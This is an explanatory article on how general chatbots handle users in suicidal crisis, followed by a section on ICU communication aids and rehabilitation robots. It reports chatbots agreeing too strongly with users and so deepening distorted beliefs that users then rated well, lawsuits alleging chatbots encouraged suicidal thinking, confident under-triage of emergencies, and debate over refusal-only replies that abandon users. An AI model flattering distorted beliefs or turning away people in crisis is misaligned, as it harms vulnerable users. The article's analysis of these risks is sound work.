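Scott Winters wants OpenAI's chatbot to end the conversation in a medical emergency. Doing the same when a person is thinking about suicide could harm them, because having someone to talk to is often part of the help. But if the chatbot keeps talking, the person may take longer to reach someone who can do more.

In the United States, people in crisis can call, text or chat online with counsellors at the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The lifeline received 16.5 million contacts in its first three years, according to the US telecoms regulator's *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2025). Many people use a general-purpose chatbot instead. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 13 to 17 million US adults use such chatbots for mental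 health support, though only some of them are in crisis.

### How a general chatbot becomes a crisis service

Suppose Owen has used a chatbot for months to write application letters after losing his job. At one in the morning, while working on a paragraph about his strengths, he types that he can't see the point any more. He could mean the paragraph, and the chatbot suggests a stronger opening sentence. Owen replies that he can't see the point of anything.

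The chatbot is now acting as a crisis service, although nobody designed it as one and Owen was not looking for one. He confided in it because it was already open and he would not have to hear anyone's reaction. Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey in which users described chatbots as accessible, affordable, private and comforting, all good reasons to turn to one at that hour.

Owen has used this chatbot for months, but only to write letters. He is now using it for help in a crisis for the first time, and his experience may mislead him, since a chatbot that is good at writing letters could be bad at helping someone in crisis.

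### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers were studying how AI might distort people's beliefs, values and actions, and they recorded users' vulnerability because they expected it to raise the risk. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations.

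1. A small model filtered out conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical work.
2. A larger model rated the rest on several scales, from none to severe. Severe vulnerability meant that a person's capacity was badly compromised, for example in an acute crisis or when their safety was in immediate danger.
3. The larger model summarised what happened in the rated conversations, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

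About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 like this. These conversations involve many kinds of crisis, including abuse and bereavement. Users did not mention self-harm in most conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability, though a notable share expressed passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing not to be alive.

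Most of these vulnerable users had some support, but it had gaps. They might have had a therapist, for instance, but hidden their symptoms. Strong support was more common than none, and even people with strong support sometimes turned to AI in a crisis. A designer therefore shouldn't assume the user has nobody else. Owen may have a sister who would want him to wake her, and a chatbot could ask about her before offering him a stranger's number.

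These figures are approximate. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, being off by one level can still mean confusing moderate with severe. The model also had to judge people's support from a single conversation. And Claude's users may differ from those of other chatbots.

### The usual safeguard, step by step

Companies differ in the details, but a typical safeguard has up to four steps.

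1. **Detect the risk.** The chatbot, or a separate program that checks its conversations, looks for signs of suicidal thinking.
2. **Change the reply.** The chatbot drops the original task, responds to the distress and refuses to give dangerous information.
3. **Give a crisis number.** This is often a standard message with a link or a button.
4. **Alert a person.** Only some systems do this. OpenAI, for example, introduced alerts in 2025 for parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's. An adult might instead name a contact in advance.

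The first three steps leave it to Owen to act. If he closes the app without calling, nobody knows. The fourth step has a third party supervise, but it also exposes him to the consequences of a false alarm.

False alarms would be common. Suppose a detector checks 300,000 conversations, of which 1,000 involve a severe crisis, close to the rate in Anthropic's study. If it catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (both invented figures), it raises 900 correct alarms and 5,980 false ones, so about one in eight is correct. When the detector is wrong, asking Owen directly whether he is thinking about suicide briefly surprises him, whereas sending the police to his door could frighten him badly and teach him never to mention his feelings again. It makes sense to ask on weak evidence and to require much stronger evidence before sending anyone.

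### Testing 15 chatbots on psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can judge how urgently someone needs psychiatric care, using 112 written cases that included depression, psychosis, eating disorders and drug use. The researchers published it in April 2026 and later revised it with some repeated runs from August. Two of them work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, and the lead author is a contractor there. Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings, and a UK AI Security Institute fund paid for the study itself.

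An LLM wrote the cases to fit four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked them. For each trial, another LLM turned a case into a message from the patient or someone close to them, including every fact needed to judge the urgency. The chatbot then chose one of the four levels.

| Urgency of the case | Right level | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 46.2% | 53.8% | – |
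| Within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Immediate | 94.4% | – | 5.5% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. In many of these replies, the chatbot identified severe deterioration but treated the absence of active suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases, so a safeguard that triggers human review only when the model reports low confidence would have missed all of them.

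The chatbots overrated urgency far more often than they underrated it, and those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate everything else more. Overrating is probably the better way to err, but someone who is told to go to an emergency department because they are sad about a rejection letter may ignore the chatbot when they really need to go.

Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. They agreed least on the middle levels, so some of the chatbots' errors there may be matters of opinion. When Weilnhammer and colleagues counted a case as an emergency only if at least 75% of clinicians had rated it as one, the chatbots missed 8.1% of emergencies.

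Companies have released stronger models since, but newer models were not clearly safer in this test. In four pairs of older and newer models from the same family, the newer model caught more emergencies in two pairs, the same number in one and fewer in one.

The test also gave the chatbots an easy version of the task, because the typical message was 564 words long and left out nothing important. Owen's first message was a short sentence that could have been about a cover letter. Ruth's chatbot had the same difficulty with her painkillers, because it needed a fact she had not mentioned.

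Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health on complete written cases and found that its alerts, which are supposed to direct people at high risk to the 988 line, appeared in some lower-risk cases but not in some where the user described a specific plan. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the underlying models without the safety software added to consumer apps, so their reassuring figure for emergencies does not show that users would see a warning. Companies have to test the whole product, including whether the alert appears.

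### The case for a short reply and a referral

Under the more cautious approach, the chatbot tells Owen it is sorry he feels this way, gives him the 988 number, encourages him to call and does nothing more.

There are good reasons to give a user in crisis a fixed reply. The chatbot cannot hear his voice or tell whether he has been drinking, and it usually can't send anyone to him. It may give bad advice, and he is in a poor state to notice. A fixed reply is also much easier to check in advance than an open conversation, in which a small mistake can grow over a hundred messages. The company's wish to avoid lawsuits is a less noble reason, but a rule made for that purpose can also protect the user.

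A short reply also limits overtrust, because the longer the chatbot responds like a counsellor, the more likely Owen is to treat it as one and put off contacting a real counsellor.

### The case for a community helper

Kaveladze and colleagues argue that chatbots abandon people in crisis when they refuse emotional support and give a standard referral instead. They call a crisis "exactly the wrong moment" for such a refusal. A teenager who mentions their distress for the first time and gets a standard referral may take it as a rejection and not try again. Others have had bad experiences with crisis lines or cannot afford the care they are sent to.

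Their model is the community helper, such as a teacher, religious leader or peer, who has learned to recognise warning signs, calm someone down and connect them with suitable support. These helpers aren't clinicians and don't provide treatment. A chatbot following the same approach would do several things for Owen.

- It would ask him directly about suicide and let his answer determine how urgently it responds.
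- It would keep talking to him before and during the referral.
- It would ask what makes calling difficult, and offer to practise the call or look for an alternative he would accept.
- If he wanted, it would help him write a safety plan, a short list of things he can do and people he can contact if the thoughts return.
- It would explain its limits and tell him that trained people are more reliable.

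The paper proposes that the chatbot should recommend emergency care when it is needed, even if the user objects. The proposal covers adults and older adolescents, and the paper recommends stricter safeguards for younger children.

Half of the paper's 14 authors work or have worked for Microsoft, and two work for LivingWorks, a company that sells suicide-prevention training. The paper also suggests protecting developers from liability if they follow agreed guidelines, which would suit Microsoft. These interests don't make its argument wrong, but the paper did not test that argument in a trial, and human helpers' success would not prove that a chatbot can do the same job.

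Both approaches give Owen the number. They disagree about what the chatbot should do if he doesn't call it.

### Whether people use the number

A crisis number helps only if people use it, and many don't intend to. In 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support app whose software identified posts that suggested a crisis and offered crisis services to the people who wrote them. Only 21.8% of these users said they were very likely to use the services. The most common obstacles included just wanting to chat and having thoughts that were too intense.

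Some users also received a short automated exchange about obstacles like these. Among people who answered a follow-up a few hours later, those who got the exchange were 23% more likely to have used a crisis service. In other words, for every 100 people who would have used one anyway, the exchange would add about 23. Fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up, so the result is less certain.

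The trial is evidence against giving people only a phone number. It doesn't show that a long conversation is better, because the successful exchange was brief and aimed only to get people to a crisis service.

Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey of US adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals, and were less concerned about harm. These people had already chosen to use a chatbot, so they were probably more favourable to using one than others would be. But their answers suggest that people who want to talk may also welcome a referral.

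### What happens in long conversations

Anthropic's study gives some support to the cautious side. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in which Claude's replies could seriously distort a person's view of reality. In most groups of these conversations, the problem got worse as the conversation went on. Claude had usually agreed too strongly with what the user already believed, rather than inventing anything, and the user had then built on that agreement.

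This pattern is dangerous for someone like Owen. If he writes that his family would be better off without him, a warm reply that treats this as an insight could strengthen the belief. The chatbot should respond to his pain without accepting the belief as true.

Distortion was also more likely when users were more vulnerable. Yet users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to conversations in general. A company that judges its crisis support by users' ratings may therefore reward distorting replies.

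These results show that prolonged agreement can be harmful, but not that prolonged support is. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distortion, and many of those were about imagined persecution or a spiritual mission, not suicide. The researchers studied each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone felt better the next day.

### What the lawsuits can and cannot show

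Families and users have brought many lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, including one by a father who alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to his 15-year-old son's death. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder accuses the chatbot of encouraging his manic thinking before he attempted suicide.

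The family of a man named Gavalas is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. According to CBS News, their complaint alleges that his vulnerability was clear from his exchanges with the chatbot, but that the system detected no risk of self-harm and "no human ever intervened". Google's spokesperson said its guardrails are meant to steer users at risk towards professional help. If the family is right, the system failed to detect the risk, so a better procedure for responding after detection would not have helped him.

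These are all allegations about chatbots that kept talking. They don't show that refusing would be safer, because lawsuits are a biased sample. Nobody sues over a conversation that helped. If a chatbot turns someone away after one message, there is no long transcript for a lawyer to quote, and the family may never learn that the conversation took place.

The evidence favours a chatbot that talks with Owen in order to connect him with another person. It would ask about suicide, help him with whatever is stopping him from calling, and stay available while he makes contact, but it would not become his nightly counsellor. If he stopped replying, it could ask once more whether he is safe and keep the crisis number on the screen, but it would have no other way to reach him unless he had agreed to one earlier. This recommendation is provisional because no trial appears to have compared this design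 with a simple referral and followed people afterwards.

### Responding to a situation without labelling the person

Suppose Owen gets through the night and returns to his letters a month later. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) argues that the chatbot should no longer treat him as a suicidal user.

Xu and colleagues reject two common approaches. Restricting sensitive conversations for everyone removes support that some people need, and may push them towards products with no safeguards. Stricter rules for listed groups, such as older adults or people with a psychiatric diagnosis, miss people who aren't on the list, such as Owen. These rules also restrict and stigmatise members of those groups who are doing well. Like Britain's financial regulator, Xu and colleagues treat vulnerability as something that can come and go.

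They propose that the chatbot respond to a "vulnerability situation", which depends on the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, the pattern developing in the exchange, and the product itself, including its memory and whether a human oversees it. They describe five kinds of vulnerability situation.

| Situation | Main danger | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Sympathetic talk delays urgent help | Interrupt, state the urgency plainly and give emergency contacts |
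| Emotional | The reply makes the distress more intense | Acknowledge the feeling before advising, and don't reassure endlessly |
| Cognitive | Agreement strengthens a false belief | Acknowledge the experience without adding to the belief |
| Autonomy | The chatbot takes over the person's decisions | Keep alternatives visible and support the person's own reasoning |
| Relational | The chatbot replaces other people | Claim no special bond and encourage human contact |

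A person can be in several of these situations at once, and the chatbot should respond to the most urgent one first. The emotional row applies if Owen is only very sad, but if he is in immediate danger, the physical row overrides the rest because continuing to explore his feelings would waste time.

Xu and colleagues add four limits. The system should infer only what it needs for its reply, so it doesn't have to decide whether Owen has depression. Its assessment should expire when the situation ends. Owen should be able to dispute the assessment and have his objection affect the conversation. Finally, the response should be no more intrusive than the danger warrants, and reversible where possible.

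This fits temporary dependence well because the special treatment ends with the crisis. A permanent label would punish Owen for his honesty, and he might not be honest if he expected one. The proposal still allows more caution with members of some groups, especially children. Their main risk may be what they learn about relationships from thousands of ordinary conversations, which no single conversation would reveal.

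But two of the limits are hard to keep. A system can detect growing attachment to a chatbot only by remembering something about the user across many conversations, and that memory could easily become the label the proposal forbids. The right to dispute an assessment is also difficult to apply in a crisis, since a person who intends to die may insist that he is fine. The limit on intrusiveness partly addresses this problem, because the chatbot can accept what Owen tells it, stop asking, and still leave the number where he can see it.

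Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is ethical, not empirical, and that current systems cannot reliably do what it requires. Testing it would require examining series of conversations, because a single good reply cannot show whether a chatbot is gradually replacing someone's friends.

### The lawsuit against the 988 line

The argument for referral depends on the service working, and a lawsuit in Pennsylvania alleges that it failed one man.

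Lisa Zoroya is suing over the death of her husband, Anthony, who lived in Gibsonia, near Pittsburgh, according to WPXI's *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (2026), published on 3 December. The defendants, whom the lawsuit accuses of systemic failures, include the 988 Lifeline, Vibrant Emotional Health, the health system UPMC and Resolve Crisis Center.

1. Anthony Zoroya contacted the line on 30 December 2024 and reached an automated system instead of a trained counsellor.
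2. He answered its prompts and indicated that he had the means to end his life.
3. The system then connected him with a crisis counsellor, and the two communicated.
4. He stopped responding. Nobody requested a wellness check or tried to follow up.
5. He was found dead the next day.

His widow claims that the providers were negligent and increased his risk of harm. No court has decided whether this is true, or whether a faster or more persistent response would have saved him.

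Four days later, *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead* (Nicol, 2026) described a lawsuit by the family of a firefighter from Munhall, also near Pittsburgh. The family alleges that after he said he intended to die, an "AI chatbot" on the national suicide line asked about his level of pain and about a survey.

The two reports probably concern the same death. Both describe a recent lawsuit by a man's family in Allegheny County, and in both he first reached an automated system on the 988 line. The reports mention different towns, but he could have lived in Gibsonia and served as a firefighter in Munhall. The match is unconfirmed because WPXI does not describe Zoroya as a firefighter, and Nicol's headline and summary do not name the man.

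WPXI's description of the automated system would fit a fixed questionnaire just as well as an LLM, so calling it an AI chatbot may mislead readers about what went wrong. Even without AI, a questionnaire can fail badly by continuing to its next question after an alarming answer. A sensible rule for either kind of system is to stop the questions and bring in a counsellor at once when an answer indicates immediate danger.

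If WPXI's account is right, though, a human had taken over by the time Zoroya fell silent. The most serious allegation is therefore about what the service does by default when someone stops answering, which it has to plan whether a person or a machine is replying. Silence may mean that the person feels better, has lost the connection or is in great danger. A crisis service could send another message, then call, and request a wellness check if the person had reported an immediate danger and still couldn't be reached.

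### California's companion chatbot law

California was among the first US states to regulate how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Its companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated interactions. Its exclusions include bots that companies use only for customer service. The law may well cover a general chatbot that can act as a friend, even if its maker sells it as an assistant.

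As signed in October 2025, the law gives operators these main duties.

- They must tell users clearly that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- They may not let the chatbot talk with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details online.
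- If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
- They must warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made.

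People harmed by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law guarantees Owen little more than the third step of the usual safeguard. It requires a referral, but not an alert to another person or a check on whether he made the call. It also leaves room for disagreement about the community helper approach, because a developer might read the duty to prevent content about suicide as a reason to end the conversation quickly. Asking Owen whether he is thinking about suicide, and listening to his answer, would serve the law's purpose better.

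The annual reports will have a similar gap. A company that shows the crisis number to 100,000 people will report 100,000 referrals, whether 200 or 20,000 of them contacted the service. Operators could learn more by asking users a day later, with their permission, whether they reached anyone and whether it helped.

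## Devices for a disability that is expected to pass

Intensive-care staff often look after patients who can't speak, although some of these patients are awake and have a lot to say. A ventilator sends air through a tube into the windpipe, bypassing the voice box, so patients can move their lips but can't make a sound.

Suppose Imran, a joiner, has Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Within a week he is too weak to breathe unaided or hold a pen. Most people with this condition recover much of their strength over the following months. Imran will first need a device to communicate, then others to help him move again, and eventually perhaps none.

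### What a patient on a ventilator can still do

Doctors insert a breathing tube through the mouth or, often when a patient needs it for longer, through an opening in the neck called a tracheostomy. Waydhas, Deffner and colleagues (*Sedation, sleep-promotion, and non-verbal and verbal communication techniques*, 2022) surveyed 81 German intensive care units about 447 patients with these tubes.

| | Tube through the mouth | Tube through the neck |
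|---|---|---|
| Could communicate by nodding or winking | just over a third | 70% |
| Could use a letter board or write | 8% | 27% |
| Under moderate or deep sedation | 71% | 27% |

About one patient in five had shown signs of delirium (acute confusion) in the previous 12 hours. The researchers had contacted 1,281 hospitals, and the units that replied may not be typical. Still, a device that requires patients to point at a screen probably excludes most of the people who need it.

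Nodding also limits Imran to answering questions that somebody thinks to ask. If his left heel hurts and the nurse asks about his throat, chest and back, he can only shake his head at each question and cannot tell the nurse about his heel.

Staff can't reliably judge his pain by watching his face. In *Behavioral pain scale may not be reliable*, Waydhas, Ull and colleagues (2024) studied 75 patients who were awake and not delirious but could not communicate adequately by gestures or writing. An experienced specialist scored their pain from their expression, arm movements and tolerance of the ventilator. The patients then rated it themselves by looking at numbers on an eye-tracking screen. The specialist's scores averaged 3.25 on a scale from 3 (no pain) to 12 (worst pain), while the patients' own ratings averaged about 4 out of 10.

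The specialist's scores did not correlate with the patients' own, whereas two ratings by the patients agreed well with each other. The specialist gave nearly everyone a score close to 3, which makes any correlation hard to find, and the study covered only patients at rest. But the difference between the averages is still worrying, because the specialist saw almost no pain in people who reported a moderate amount.

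### Letter boards and eye tracking

A letter board needs no electricity and very little strength. *Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface* describes how a man with almost complete paralysis used one at home. A caregiver held up a frame printed with groups of letters, and he looked at the group containing the letter he wanted. The caregiver read out the letters in that group until he twitched an eyebrow to choose one, then they moved on to the next letter. Imran could spell "heel" this way in four rounds if someone had time to stay and help him.

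An eye tracker lets a patient choose between options without a helper reading them out. Its camera follows the patient's eyes, and the computer treats their gaze as a mouse pointer. In *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, ventilated patients learned the technique by playing a simple puzzle game for about ten minutes. Staff then calibrated the device using nine points on the screen, and had to repeat the calibration before every session.

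A device's settings can determine whether a patient appears to understand speech. In *Assessing oral comprehension with an eye tracking based innovative device*, Bodet-Contentin, Messet-Charrière and colleagues (2022) used a recorded voice to ask participants to look at the picture that matched a description. An answer counted only if they kept their eyes on the picture for three of the six seconds available. Healthy volunteers typically got 93% right, and critically ill patients 38%.

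Waydhas, Gaschler and colleagues (2022), in *Failing an automated comprehension test while being able to report on needs*, object that many patients cannot hold their gaze for so long. Earlier work found that even one second tired patients, and it recommended 0.6 seconds. Waydhas and colleagues also calculate that guessing alone would have scored about 35%. In their reply, Messet-Charrière, Ehrmann and Bodet-Contentin (2023) dispute this calculation and put the guessing rate much lower.

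The objection about gaze time is convincing, whoever is right about guessing. A test that requires a three-second gaze measures stamina as well as comprehension, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that a tired patient lacks decision-making capacity. With a shorter gaze, the computer will register more choices that the patient never meant to make, though asking him to confirm important answers would catch some of these.

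### Software that reads lips

Patients on ventilators often mouth words, but most people are bad at lip-reading. An app called SRAVI records a short video of the patient's lips, compares the movements with a fixed list of phrases, and shows the three most likely matches. The patient confirms the right one or indicates that none is right.

Musalia, Laha and colleagues (2023) tested a phrase-recognition app with 14 tracheostomy patients in the north-west of England (*A user evaluation of speech/phrase recognition software in critically ill patients*). The app's better method ranked the right phrase first in 75% of usable recordings and included it in its three suggestions in 86%. However, 100 of the 616 recordings were unusable, and counting them as failures lowers the second figure to about 72%.

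The app did not work at all for two patients. One lay at an angle that hid the lips from the camera, and the other felt too unwell to continue after four recordings. The researchers had already excluded people who were sedated, too ill or markedly confused. More than a third of the usable recordings came from a single patient, for whom the app worked especially well. The app's maker took part in the study.

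Results were worse among 16 American patients who had just had their voice box removed. In *Utility of a Novel Mobile Lip‐Reading Application for Patients After Total Laryngectomy* (Fassler, Krishnapura and colleagues, 2026), the app identified the right phrase on the first attempt 43% of the time and within three attempts 67% of the time. These patients have permanently lost their natural voice, but they can learn other ways of speaking once they have healed, so they need the app mainly for the first days or weeks.

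Each patient got a tutorial of 15 to 30 minutes on the day after the operation, then another five to ten minutes of help a day. The researchers suggest letting future patients practise before surgery. That seems an easy improvement, because these patients, unlike Imran, usually know they are about to lose their voice.

### Whether the aids help

Research on communication aids has mostly not measured whether they let people communicate. Cochrane's *Strategies to help adults with a breathing tube to communicate*, a review of the evidence up to July 2020, found 11 studies with 1,931 participants. None of the eight studies of boards and apps reported how many patients expressed at least one symptom, need or preference. Patients may have been more satisfied with a communication board, but the reviewers had very little confidence in that result and could not recommend one aid over another.

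Better communication might also reduce delirium, since a confused patient can stay better oriented if people can explain things to him and understand his replies. The best evidence so far covers only speaking to patients, not understanding their replies. *The Effect of Family Voice Interventions on Delirium Incidence and Duration*, published in April 2026, combines seven randomised trits in which 582 patients heard relatives' voices, live or recorded, or received usual care. The voices cut the odds of delirium by about 61%. If 30 in 100 patients would otherwise have become delirious, a reduction of that size would lower the number to about 14.

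This doesn't show that speech aids prevent delirium, because the patients were listening and not necessarily replying. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Eyecontrol coMmunication Platform for dEliRium manaGemEnt in Intensive Care Units (EMERGE)* tested an eye-controlled device for this purpose. The hospital listed the trial as completed in November 2025 but does not appear to have published results. In the meantime, a recording from Imran's sister costs almost nothing and requires no effort from him.

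### When the machine finishes the sentence

SRAVI is limited to the phrases on its list. Newer systems use large language models to build whole sentences, which gives patients more freedom, but the software can also add things they did not say. *Wearable intelligent throat enables natural speech in stroke patients with dysarthria* (January 2026) describes a neck sensor that picks up throat muscle vibrations and the pulse. A language model then corrects mistakes and makes the sentences more coherent and emotionally expressive. Five stroke patients with slurred speech tested it, and 2.9% of sentences contained an error. At that rate, a patient who spoke 50 sentences a day would have one or two come out wrong.

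Suppose Imran has a similar device and mouths "no more" while a nurse is clearing his airway. The software reads in his chart that he had morphine an hour ago and announces, "No more pain medicine, please." The nurse hears a polite, complete sentence and has no reason to doubt it. Imran would have to use the same device to object, and he is exhausted.

A hesitant or garbled sentence would have been safer, because the nurse would have asked the patient what he meant. A fluent sentence hides the device's uncertainty, and a patient too weak to object can appear to agree with it.

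- It shows the words it actually recognised before offering a fuller sentence.
- It treats silence as "not confirmed". Imran confirms with a blink or nod that the nurse can see for herself, so that a fault in the software can't also fake his consent.
- For anything serious, such as refusing treatment, the nurse asks again the other way round. If he has just said yes to "Do you want to stop the morphine?", she asks "Do you want to keep it?"

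These checks take time and effort, and Imran is tired, so a request for another blanket should not require them. When the tube comes out and his voice returns, the device can be removed without first being made gradually less helpful, because he has no reason to become good at communicating without his voice.

### A robot that helps a little less each time

But Imran has to practise moving his arms, and a machine that moves them for him could take away that practice. Rehabilitation therapists therefore try to give the least help that still lets a patient complete the movement, and engineers have built "assist-as-needed" robots on the same principle.

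A simple version follows one rule after every attempt:

next assistance = *f* × present assistance + *g* × movement error

Here *f* is the share of its help that the robot keeps when the movement goes well. It must be below 1, or the help would never fade. *g* is how much help the robot adds for each unit of error.

Suppose it takes 10 units of force to lift Imran's hand to a shelf, and each missing unit leaves it 1 cm short. The robot begins with 8 units, *f* is 0.5 and *g* is 1. In the first example, Imran gets stronger.

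| Attempt | Imran's force | Robot's force | Shortfall | Robot's next force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 cm | 0.5 × 8 + 0 = 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 cm | 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 cm | 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 cm | 0.5 × 3 + 0 = 1.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 |

The robot halves its help after a perfect lift and keeps it the same when the patient falls 2 cm short. By the fifth attempt, he is doing most of the lifting. But he could instead never contribute more than 2 units and let the robot do the rest.

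| Attempt | Imran's force | Robot's force | Shortfall | Robot's next force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 cm | 0.5 × 8 + 0 = 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 cm | 0.5 × 4 + 4 = 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 cm | 0.5 × 6 + 2 = 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 cm | 0.5 × 5 + 3 = 5.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 cm | 0.5 × 5.5 + 2.5 = 5.25 |

The robot settles at about 5.3 units, and his hand keeps stopping about 2.7 cm below the shelf, which gives him a reason to push harder. If *f* were 0.9, the robot would settle at about 7.3 units and his hand would stop only 0.7 cm short, so he could go on contributing 2 units and hardly notice the gap.

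The second table would be the same if Imran were trying as hard as he could. The rule responds only to error, and weakness and lack of effort can produce the same error, so a therapist still has to watch him and adjust the settings.

### Slacking

Engineers call this loss of effort "slacking", although it is largely automatic. According to *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons*, people trying to save effort may learn to supply only the force a task requires, while the machine does most of the work. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes a model in which the nervous system balances the size of its errors against the effort of correcting them. If a robot keeps the errors small, the patient gains very little from extra effort.

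Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, calculated how fast the robot's help has to fade. They derived a more detailed version of the rule above by minimising a weighted sum of the squared error and the squared assistance. They had already found that people adjust their own muscle force in a similar way, keeping on average 76% of it from one step to the next when there is no error to correct. The robot must therefore keep less than 76% of its help from one step to the next, and with their settings the formula gives about 40%.

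The comparison matters because both partners ease off when a movement goes well, and the one that eases off more slowly ends up doing most of the work. Suppose Imran and the robot each supply 5 units and the lift is perfect. At these rates, he drops to 3.8 units. A robot that keeps 40% drops to 2, which leaves a large shortfall that he feels and responds to. A robot that keeps 90% drops only to 4.5, so it supplies more of the lift than he does and leaves him a much smaller shortfall to respond to.

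The team tested this on ten healthy adults walking on a treadmill. A robot attached to the lower leg imitated an impairment by pushing the leg upwards at each step with a force of about 6% of body weight. The robot then helped by cancelling part of this push. With this help, people made much smaller errors at first and still learned to counter the push. But the help never faded completely, because even a healthy person's steps vary and the robot kept correcting that variation. Once the researchers made the robot ignore normal variation, its help fell to zero for everyone.

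Four participants also walked with a robot set to keep 90% of its help. It cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push for the four of them. To find out what people had learned, the researchers switched everything off without warning. Someone who has learned to push down against the robot will then briefly step too low. This misstep was significantly smaller after the 90% setting, so the participants had learned less.

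Four healthy people are a small sample, and they learned in minutes what patients may need months to relearn. But Wolbrecht, Reinkensmeyer and two colleagues found similar behaviour in 2008 in stroke patients, who reduced their effort when they could and let a robotic arm support do the lifting. The patients took a more active part when the robot was programmed to let its force decay.

### Whether patients recover better

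More effort during training should lead to a better recovery, and some evidence suggests that it does. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, from July 2026, cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more regained less movement. This is only a correlation, and people with worse injuries may both improve less and rely on the robot more.

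The largest well-known trial, RATULS, had discouraging results. Rodgers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 770 British stroke patients to training with a robot, an equally frequent programme with therapists, or usual care. Arm function improved enough to meet the researchers' target in 44% of the robot group, 50% of the therapist group and 42% of the usual-care group. The differences were not statistically significant.

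RATULS compared a robot with other kinds of care, so it doesn't show whether a robot that gradually reduces its help is better than one that doesn't. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups the same robot for the same number of hours and vary only *f*. Engineers are still refining the rule, for instance in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* (April 2026).

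Emken and colleagues acknowledge that fading can also slow learning, since it exposed their participants to the full difficulty only gradually. Exaggerating errors may teach faster than reducing them for movements where a mistake is harmless, such as reaching for a shelf, but a mistake on the stairs can cause a dangerous fall.

### Why people stop using devices

Imran will leave hospital with equipment, and some of it will eventually go unused. Betsy Phillips and Hongxin Zhao surveyed 227 American adults with disabilities and reported in 1993 that they had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. Abandonment was more likely when suppliers had not considered the user's opinion, the device had been easy to obtain, it performed badly, or the user's needs had changed.

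Later estimates of abandonment vary widely. *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements* gives the commonly reported rate as about 30% within a year of delivery. *From abandonment to adoption* (January 2026) cites 17% after three months for magnifiers and filters from a low-vision clinic, and up to 78% for hearing aids. It counts switching to a different type of device as abandonment, so these numbers include people who found something better. It finds little research on abandoned apps.

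For temporary disability, the figures have a more basic problem. A person who recovers should stop using the device, so nonuse can result from recovery as well as failure. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke*, an interview study from October 2026, had ten participants. Nine had used a standing frame during rehabilitation, and all nine had stopped. Some no longer needed it, and some found it too expensive or bulky for a home. One person still needed a frame after discharge but could not get one.

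A count of abandoned devices would not distinguish the recovered patients from the one who went without. A more useful follow-up would record whether the person can now do what the device was for. The study also shows that help often ends on the day of discharge, which depends on hospital beds and budgets as much as on how well the patient can walk.

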